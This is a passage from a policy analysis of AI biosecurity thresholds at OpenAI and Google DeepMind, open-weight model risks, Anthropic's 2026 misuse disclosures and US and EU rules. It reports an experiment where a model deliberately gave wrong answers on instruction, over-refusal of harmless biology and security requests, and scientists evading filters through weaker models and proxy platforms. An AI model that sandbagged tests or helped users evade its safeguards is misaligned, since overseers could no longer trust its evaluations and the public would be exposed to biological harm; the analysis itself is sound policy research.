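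Astra did this because it was instructed to, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But the experiment does weaken the case for treating a low score as proof of inability. Counting refusals as correct would not solve this problem, because a deliberately wrong answer is not a refusal.

### What High and Critical have meant in practice

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests and uses classifiers to block dangerous answers that get past this training. It can ban users who keep making such requests, and it gives vetted organisations wider access for legitimate research. Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries more about repeated, tailored help than about a single dangerous answer.

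SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

No OpenAI model had reached Critical in biology by September 2026, but events in cybersecurity show how the company applies that threshold. That summer, OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, with stronger safeguards and more monitoring.

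OpenAI acted in this case because it could not rule out the danger, which is closer to Anthropic's 2025 rule than to OpenAI's own reasoning about Critical biology. The case also shows that a required halt can be short, since OpenAI both writes the missing standard and decides whether it has met it. That may be reasonable if the new safeguards work, but the barrier proved less firm than the phrase "halt further development" suggests.

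The policy may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Astra's card, published 16 days later, still used the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is organised by stages of a model's life, from research to public release, rather than by type of weapon.

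The people who apply the policy have changed too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. Nobody disputes that separate leaders now handle different dangers, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The leader for biology and chemistry reports to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may judge their own field better under this arrangement, but a company also needs someone to check that it applies the same standard of evidence in every field.

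### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level for CBRN uplift if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind judges this against reference scenarios.

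An alert threshold is set below that level. It is a result on early-warning tests that indicates a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Suppose the critical level corresponded to 70 points on some test, and models gained up to ten points between rounds. With an alert at 60, a model that scored 59 could reach at most 69 by the next round, still below the critical level.

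The margin works only if the company can estimate how fast models improve and where the critical level lies on its tests. Both are hard in biology, where nobody knows what score makes a model useful to an attacker. Once a model has passed the alert threshold, the margin offers no further protection, and safety depends on the closer assessment that follows.

When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan for internal governance councils to approve. If a model has reached that level, the company makes it generally available only after a governance council accepts a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

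Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reasons at length before answering, was the first Gemini model to set off the CBRN alert. Google released it to subscribers on 1 August 2025, 15 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. Google reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to pass the alert threshold. Google had not established that the model had reached the critical level, but added safeguards as a precaution and continued its assessment.

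In November 2025 Google judged that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached the critical level. It found the model's information about these weapons accurate and occasionally usable, but generally too incomplete to make attackers with low to medium resources significantly more capable.

### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ability counts | Novices with a basic technical background for High; experts, or the model working alone, for Critical | People with low to medium resources |
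| What moves a model across | Scores above indicative thresholds, along with expert judgement | An assessment of how much harm the model's help could add in reference scenarios |
| Safety margin | No separate level, but OpenAI may classify a model as High without proof | An alert threshold below the critical level |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group and under a board committee's oversight | Internal governance councils |
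| What must follow | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Alert: an assessment and a response plan. Critical level: an approved safety case before general release |

The first row matters because scientific training and money don't always go together. OpenAI's High threshold concerns what people know, while Google DeepMind's concerns the resources they have. A model that helped a well-funded group without scientific training might therefore count fully towards OpenAI's threshold but less clearly towards Google DeepMind's. The reverse might be true of a model that helped a trained biologist with little money.

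The companies are also cautious in different ways. Google DeepMind has a formal margin, but a model that passes it does not automatically require the safeguards for the critical level. OpenAI has no formal margin, but it counts a model's refusals as correct answers and acts when the result is unclear. This approach has protected against underestimating models at the High threshold, though it depends on OpenAI continuing to choose caution.

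Both companies leave the final decision to their own staff, and outsiders have trouble comparing the results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats as an obstacle to oversight. GovAI also points out that companies pay less consistent attention to the risks of special access programmes, where vetted users may get answers that the public cannot.

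### One test result under both policies

A hypothetical unreleased model scores 50% on the Virology Capabilities Test and passes two of OpenAI's other three thresholds for High. Specialists find that it explains single steps well, but that its longer plans contain mistakes a beginner would not notice. Nobody has tested it in a laboratory.

OpenAI would probably treat this model as High, since the result closely resembles Astra's. The model's mistakes would not change that classification, because OpenAI's specialists found serious mistakes in ChatGPT agent's advice too. OpenAI would have to put the full High safeguards in place before release, and could relax them later if laboratory studies showed that novices gained little from the model.

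At Google DeepMind, the same scores would probably set off an alert, and the specialists' findings would then matter much more. If the model's mistakes would stop people with few resources from succeeding in the reference scenarios, the company could conclude that the model was below the critical level, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro. It might still add safeguards, as it did for Deep Think, but under its policy, it would make that choice in the response plan.

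Suppose a laboratory trial follows in which five of 75 novices succeed with the model and five of 75 succeed without it. OpenAI might cite the result as a reason to lift the High classification, and Google DeepMind might cite it to support its judgement that the model is below the line. Neither should give it much weight, because the trial, like the one in 2025, would be too small.

OpenAI's rule is the safer of the two for this model because it keeps safeguards in place while the evidence is unclear. However, the model then refuses harmless questions from biologists. Google DeepMind's rule could avoid these refusals, but only if the company has assessed the scenarios correctly. Outsiders cannot check the scenarios, which the company has good reason to keep private.

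## Models whose weights anyone can download

If OpenAI or Google DeepMind misjudges a model, it can tighten a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model, because the model runs on systems the company controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up these options. Open-weight models are therefore the hardest case for capability thresholds, because crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards and most safeguards depend on the developer controlling access.

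### Why a release is final

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because taking the files off a website does not remove the copies people already have.

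Developers of closed models also adjust their biology safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models refuse hazardous requests and answer harmless ones. Over three months in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous requests rose by almost 30%, while it answered as many harmless ones as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less strict over the same period, so developers can improve a closed model's safeguards after release but do not always do so.

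The developer of an open-weight model cannot see who is using it or for what. Anyone with the files and enough skill can remove the safeguards and share the altered version with people who lack that skill. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters, which would fill about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. Many people therefore use open models through hosting companies, which could screen requests, but each host's rules cover only its own users.

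One developer's caution does not restrict what others release. SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available. This argument holds only for help that open models can already give, so the value of those safeguards depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### Open models that outscore virologists

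Reflection AI compared its first open-weight model, Beam, with other open-weight models on the text-only part of the revised Virology Capabilities Test. Beam and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Inkling 1T scored slightly higher, while Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 each scored 50.5%. At least six open-weight models therefore scored more than twice as high as the experts, who averaged 21.1%.

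All six also score well above the 31% that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached its High threshold, although OpenAI uses the original version of the test. A closed model at that threshold would need safeguards against misuse before release. An open-weight developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but cannot make sure the model keeps refusing them.

### How many months behind

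The virology test is a poor measure of how long open models took to catch up, because SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the original version, while Reflection AI used the text-only part of the revised version. Two of SecureBio's other tests allow a rough comparison.

A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test in early April 2026, the highest score SecureBio had recorded for a model that answered at least half the questions. Kimi K3, an open model, later scored 59.3%. People were using it by 24 September, so an open model matched GPT-5.5 within about five and a half months. The gap would be longer if measured from the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That model did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered but refused more than half of them.

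On the pathogen test, which is closer to virology, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% in April. The best open model in Reflection AI's comparison, published seven months later, scored 61%. Open models therefore probably lag GPT-5.5 on this test by more than seven months, although the two groups may have used slightly different versions of it.

Half a year is a reasonable estimate from these two results, give or take a few months. SecureBio gives a shorter figure of about four months, but *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on its refusal test, lists a comparison of general ability by Epoch AI among its references, so the figure is probably not specific to biology. Estimates for other abilities are similar:

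| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

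Six months is little time for gathering evidence. The results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices appeared six months after its last session. If a similar trial found that a closed model was dangerous, an equally capable open model might already be available by the time the results appeared.

### Who publishes a risk assessment

Reflection AI published a detailed biological assessment of Beam and rated the risk "Limited" because the model added nothing material to what comparable open models already offered. Similarly, Meta found that its open Code World Model performed no better in biology than open models of similar ability, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI published a study of its open-weight gpt-oss models when it released them in August 2025.

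Other developers have disclosed much less. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological results from DeepSeek or Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. DeepSeek does not appear to have published any since, so much of the public evidence about DeepSeek V4 Pro's knowledge of virology comes from a competitor. Z.ai says it evaluated the safety of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but its main public concern was cybersecurity.

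Comparing a new model with existing open models makes sense for a single release, because people would still have had GLM-5.2 if Beam had been withheld. But the baseline rises each time a better open model is released. If developers treat a gain of two points over the best open model as immaterial, five such releases in a row would raise the best score by ten points without any developer reporting a material increase in risk.

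### The case for openness

Some safety research requires the weights, because researchers need to examine or change a model's inner workings. Open weights also let outsiders scrutinize a model without the developer's permission. Reflection AI could test 12 rival models and publish the results, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Open models can also be more useful to biologists than closed ones. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking several models about a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge, but virologists face similar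 refusals because closed models' filters are strictest in virology.

The benefits of open weights may be greatest for scientists with the fewest alternatives. A laboratory with a poor internet connection, or one that must keep patient data on its own premises, can run an open model locally. Researchers can adapt the model to a language or a local disease that a large company has little reason to prioritise, and they don't have to pass a foreign company's identity check. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that open weights spread control of AI beyond a few powerful companies and countries.

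Defenders may also need an open model in an emergency. When an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 in its defence after a closed commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Virology filters could similarly block requests from health workers responding to an outbreak. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, goes further, arguing that security comes from openness rather than barriers, according to Popa's *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (2026).

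These benefits are a strong reason to release most models. They are a weaker reason to release the small part of biological knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm, since few of the benefits depend on it. The practical question is whether a developer can leave out that knowledge and release the rest.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot rely on safeguards it no longer controls, so it should assess what a skilled attacker could get the model to do. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and let it browse the web. The model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold.

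This was much better evidence than a test of the ordinary model with its refusals in place. But OpenAI later described its models from before ChatGPT agent as "on the cusp" of High, so the margin may have been small. The conclusion also has to remain true for as long as copies exist, and someone may later find a better way to train the model or connect it to a tool that did not exist when OpenAI tested it.

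Tse and colleagues conclude that open models should have lower capability thresholds than closed ones. If a closed model's filters stop nine in ten dangerous requests, an unfiltered model of the same ability will answer ten times as many. The recommendation is more credible because Z.ai, which releases open models, helped write it. However, their framework does not give a score at which a developer should withhold the weights, and the evidence from virology tests is too weak to set one.

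### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Users cannot simply persuade a model to reveal something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. A keyword search flagged documents, and in one version a small language model then selected which of those to keep. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

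The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing biology. They also lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as Beam, and the researchers measured knowledge mainly with textbook-style questions. The study therefore doesn't show whether filtering would leave a much larger model without the practical judgement that the virology test measures. Casper and colleagues report that other researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and suggest that success may depend on the details.

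A study of protein models, which learn from biological sequences rather than ordinary text, gives more reason for doubt. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. This made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave, especially the larger models. However, further training on the missing data restored the lost performance at modest cost. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing weights, but this justification looks weak for protein models.

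It is also difficult to decide how much to filter out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Removing most of virology might therefore be effective, but it would make the model less useful to the scientists in poorer countries who may need it most. Removing only a few topics would preserve more of the benefit, but the model might use related material to work out some of what was removed.

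A developer has to choose a data filter before training, when it does not yet know how capable the model will be. If later tests show that the filter failed, the developer may have to train the model again. Beam's filters removed personal data and sexual content but not dangerous biology, though Reflection AI says future filtering will target specific harms.

### Delaying release

A developer can keep the weights private while outsiders test the model. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered the model more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. A researcher at Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, says in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on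 safety grounds.

Delaying release preserves most of the benefits of openness while giving the developer a chance to find problems it can still fix and giving others time to prepare. But once the weights are out, the risk is the same as if there had been no delay, unless the developer has changed the model or the world has become better protected. A delay also helps less if another developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime. Governments could impose a common rule. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, July 2026) reported that policy analysts thought China might soon tighten its regulation.

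### Controls outside the model

Someone planning an attack needs materials as well as advice. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence, and these checks work the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any.

Such checks protect only against people who must buy from a company that runs them. Reflection AI's computer-based tests suggest that open models may already give some help in defeating the checks, but nobody placed a real order, so the results do not show what a supplier would have accepted. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. The analysis suggests that restricting information and materials might stop a lone attacker but mostly not a state.

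Tse and colleagues think the threshold for an open model should depend partly on these outside protections. A model might be acceptable if all suppliers checked their orders, but too dangerous if few did. This is sensible, but the developer does not run the checks and cannot withdraw the model if suppliers later relax them.

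## Misuse disclosed in September 2026 and the call for fixed triggers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic found these cases by investigating suspicious accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. The company did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. As far as the company knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

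Nobody had agreed what should happen when such a sign appeared, and the disclosure made this old problem more urgent. A month later Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, proposed a set of triggers, each an observable sign paired with an action agreed in advance.

### What Anthropic found

Three of the cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. Anthropic treated all five as dual-use research. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because doing so could expose the scientists to harm.

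| Case | Field | What the filters did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Viruses | Blocked the original requests | Later, editing of research documents |
| 2 | Viruses | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Study planning, data analysis and editing |
| 3 | Viruses | Let the work through | A complete grant application, in about an hour |
| 4 | Toxins | Let most of the work through | Help with a database and design software |
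| 5 | Toxins | Let most of the work through | Help with computer-based design and progress reports |

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for proposed gain-of-function research at a military institute. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where the company does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, and warned governments and other AI companies.

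The filter had worked, but the ban only interrupted the scientists' access. The operator returned within days, and the platform's developer then arranged for more permissive models to receive the questions that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because the filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work, the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was limited, mostly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given. That is plausible for models of that age, but the estimate is Anthropic's own and reflects well on the company's decisions.

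The filters blocked much less in the other three cases. They allowed the third because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They allowed most of the toxin work because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas these scientists were studying new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intentions from highly technical requests. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

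Some accounts overstated how much the filters blocked. Claude did most of what the scientists asked in three of the five cases, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, introduced all five as "concerning chats" that Anthropic had blocked.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from regions where it is not available, so the company did not have to decide whether the research was dangerous. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken this rule, and the filters would probably have let most of the work through.

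### What the cases leave open

Anthropic could not tell whether anyone meant to build a weapon. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, acknowledged this in an interview with the New York Times but said that gain-of-function research by a military institution was concerning (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The company said the cases were evidence that state-linked scientists doing significant dual-use research routinely evade its controls, but not that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

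The effect of Claude's help is just as uncertain, because nobody knows what the scientists would have done without it. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a good deal of time, but someone able to run the project could presumably have written one without Claude. Anthropic did not report that any experiment had taken place or succeeded because of Claude.

The cases also do not show how common such work is. Anthropic chose them as notable examples from the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Gounder notes that the company did not say how many of the rest were potentially dangerous. The search also covered only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, so it cannot support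 an estimate for all of Claude's users.

### Alarm and scepticism

Two former US officials who read the report before publication were alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw defence against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons at the Pentagon under President Obama, told the New York Times that the report contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

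Weber's description assumes an answer to the question that Anthropic had left open. He may have seen or inferred more than the published report contains, but the report does not identify anyone as a weapons developer. His recommendation to limit these abilities to trusted researchers would make sense even if all five projects were legitimate, as long as the next one might not be.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report already cause disease in some part of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement is weak evidence too, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the scientist's publications, the institution's funding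 and links, and any other signs that the country had such a programme.

The disagreement depends partly on how to interpret the scientists' secrecy. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but it may also show only that scientists want the best tools for their careers. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide their location, so a disguised location is almost no help in telling vaccine research from weapons research. The fifth case includes a somewhat stronger sign, because the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. Someone might do that to hide a weapons project or to protect unpublished results from competitors.

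Others doubted that the help mattered much. In a newsletter published on Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argued that Claude had only sped up access to knowledge and that the scientists still had to do the physical work. This is a good argument about beginners, who usually have no laboratory, but it is weaker here because at least two of the virus projects seem to have had access to suitable facilities or materials. For a scientist who already has both, faster planning and analysis may remove one of the main remaining delays.

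In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that the tools cannot invent a virus from scratch and that people still need laboratory supplies. He illustrates the change with proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025.

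Kaelber's example comes from specialised biological models rather than chatbots, and he expects chatbot safeguards to do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. He would put most of the effort into building the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, which would help regardless of who, if anyone, caused the outbreak.

### Trained scientists and thresholds written for novices

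Most thresholds describe people with less expertise than the scientists in these cases. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, and Anthropic's CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background. Companies chose such users because a model that made beginners capable would greatly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security specialists, who saw AI's chief threat as lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states.

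The companies' higher thresholds do cover experts, but they require much more of the model. Under Anthropic's CB-2, it would have to replace rare specialists. Anthropic reported nothing close to that in the five cases, in which Claude drafted documents, analysed data and helped with software for people who already knew their field.

Such users can fall between the two thresholds because they have too much training for the lower one and may receive too little help for the higher one. This gap may not matter much if the help only saves a few hours of writing. It would matter more if a model let a capable laboratory do several years' work in one year, because no threshold based on beginners would detect the change.

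Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity specialists had expected language models to "raise the floor" by helping novices, and specialised biological models to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts. They argue that coding agents complicate this division, because a language model that writes software can help someone build or modify a specialised biological tool. The fourth case fits this argument because the researcher used Claude, a general-purpose language model, to develop design software.

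This doesn't show that novices are less dangerous than companies thought. None of the five cases involved a novice, but that is only weak evidence that few novices are attempting misuse. A novice who asked an obviously dangerous question would probably trigger the filters at once and leave little to investigate, whereas a scientist with a long project produces thousands of messages. Anthropic also selected the cases for their novelty.

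### Panjabi's three triggers

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) bases his model on a 2023 alert. The White House Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately.

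Panjabi advised him to wait. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger, so Panjabi knew what to look for. His team and health officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unusual rise in cases. He argues that the agreed trigger kept officials from escalating a false emergency and would have stopped them from dismissing a real one.

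The example shows how a trigger can prevent an overreaction. It is weaker evidence that a trigger would catch a real emergency in time, because no emergency occurred. The officials also had advantages that people monitoring AI lack. They knew which measurement mattered, had figures from normal years, and could get new ones quickly.

Panjabi proposes three signs for AI and biology:

| Sign | Paired action |
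|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace what the tools produce |
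| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers screen more of what customers ask for |

Panjabi deliberately leaves dangerous answers from a model off his list because a written protocol does not give anyone the DNA, equipment or laboratory needed to carry it out. Each sign he does list would suggest that the barrier between knowing and doing had begun to weaken. Dangerous answers would also be an impractical trigger, because leading models now routinely give expert-level answers and would set it off constantly.

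Panjabi applies the same reasoning to Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed a threshold for biological attacks in 2026. He agrees that a threshold was crossed, but points out that no action followed because nobody had decided beforehand what crossing it should trigger.

His own scheme is less precise than the bird flu example because it does not clearly separate detecting a sign from responding to it. In 2023 these were separate steps, with emergency-room data gathered to detect the sign and vaccines funded in response. In the new scheme, officials would often need a watermark to know that a sequence came from an AI tool, so developers would have to add watermarks before the second sign could appear. Independent testing before release is also a way to find the first sign. Most of the paired actions are therefore steps to take now, and the scheme offers less guidance on what to do once a sign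 is confirmed, such as whether a government should restrict the model or warn suppliers about particular orders.

The wording would also need numbers. "Substantially reduced" could mean that novices succeed 1.5 times as often with a model, or five times as often. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had a less than even chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, so a government that waited for proof of the third sign might wait for years because nobody had run a large enough trial. Agreeing on a figure and a trial to measure it would bring the sign closer to the test Panjabi had in 2023.

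The five cases that Panjabi cites as a reason for concern would probably not have set off any of his triggers. The users were trained scientists, which rules out the first trigger. Anthropic did not report that anyone had ordered an AI-generated sequence, and the cases include no measurement of how much hands-on experience the work required. This may be the right result if the projects were legitimate. But the scheme, like the companies' lower thresholds, barely covers skilled people who become more productive. A fourth trigger could cover them, such as independent evidence that a model had cut the time an experienced team needed for a dangerous stage of work.

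### What the White House Accord asks for

Panjabi wrote soon after the White House had chosen a looser arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement on "superintelligence" on 29 September 2026. The agreement is voluntary, though its supporters call it "morally binding", according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

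Under the White House Accord on Superintelligence, companies are to have four layers of safeguards: controls on their most advanced models, internal monitoring of those controls, independent auditors and board oversight. The controls should address biosecurity, among other risks. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

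The layers could improve how reliably companies follow their own rules. An outside auditor might well have noticed that Anthropic's biological filters were off for its contractors. But an auditor can check only whether a company has done what it promised. Panjabi objects that the Accord largely leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. A company could satisfy all four layers without naming a result that would stop a release.

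An earlier federal measure, an executive order of June 2026, has the same limit. It set up a government review of advanced models before release, but companies choose whether to take part and can release a model without the government's approval, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited Anthropic with catching the five cases and publishing them. He considered it a serious problem that no US government policy requires developers to assess their models for national-security-level biological risks.

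Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Doing so would make the audits compulsory, but it would create a trigger only if the government also specified which findings should lead to which actions.

### California, New York and the European Union

Some duties are already law under California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

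In that phrase, "expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it. The definition therefore covers help given to trained scientists, whom novice-based thresholds leave out, as well as help given to beginners. A high benchmark score alone does not meet the definition, because the model must also create a foreseeable risk of mass harm.

The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, but only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer cannot use this exception merely because a rival's model gives the same answer. This standard is stricter than the one Reflection AI used for Beam, which it compared with other open-weight models.

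The law's main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it applies. This slightly qualifies Gounder's point that no US law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught the first case. California did not require the filter, but the state can penalise a company that fails to apply a safeguard included in its published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold.

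California's law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from redefining CB-2 in May 2026, as long as the company disclosed the change.

The state itself sets only one kind of trigger, a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. The five cases would probably not qualify, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the deception came from the users.

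The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included at least 100 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon. That was a trigger with a required action, although the word "unreasonable" was largely open to interpretation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

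The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes biological risk in two parts: making it significantly easier for malicious people to start, and significantly increasing the harm they could do. The second part can apply to experts. Companies that sign the code must define tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risk, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

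| Measure | What sets off a duty to act | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No fixed sign | The company decides |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | A report to the state; any limit on the model depends on the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | A report to the state; any limit on the model depends on the company's own framework |
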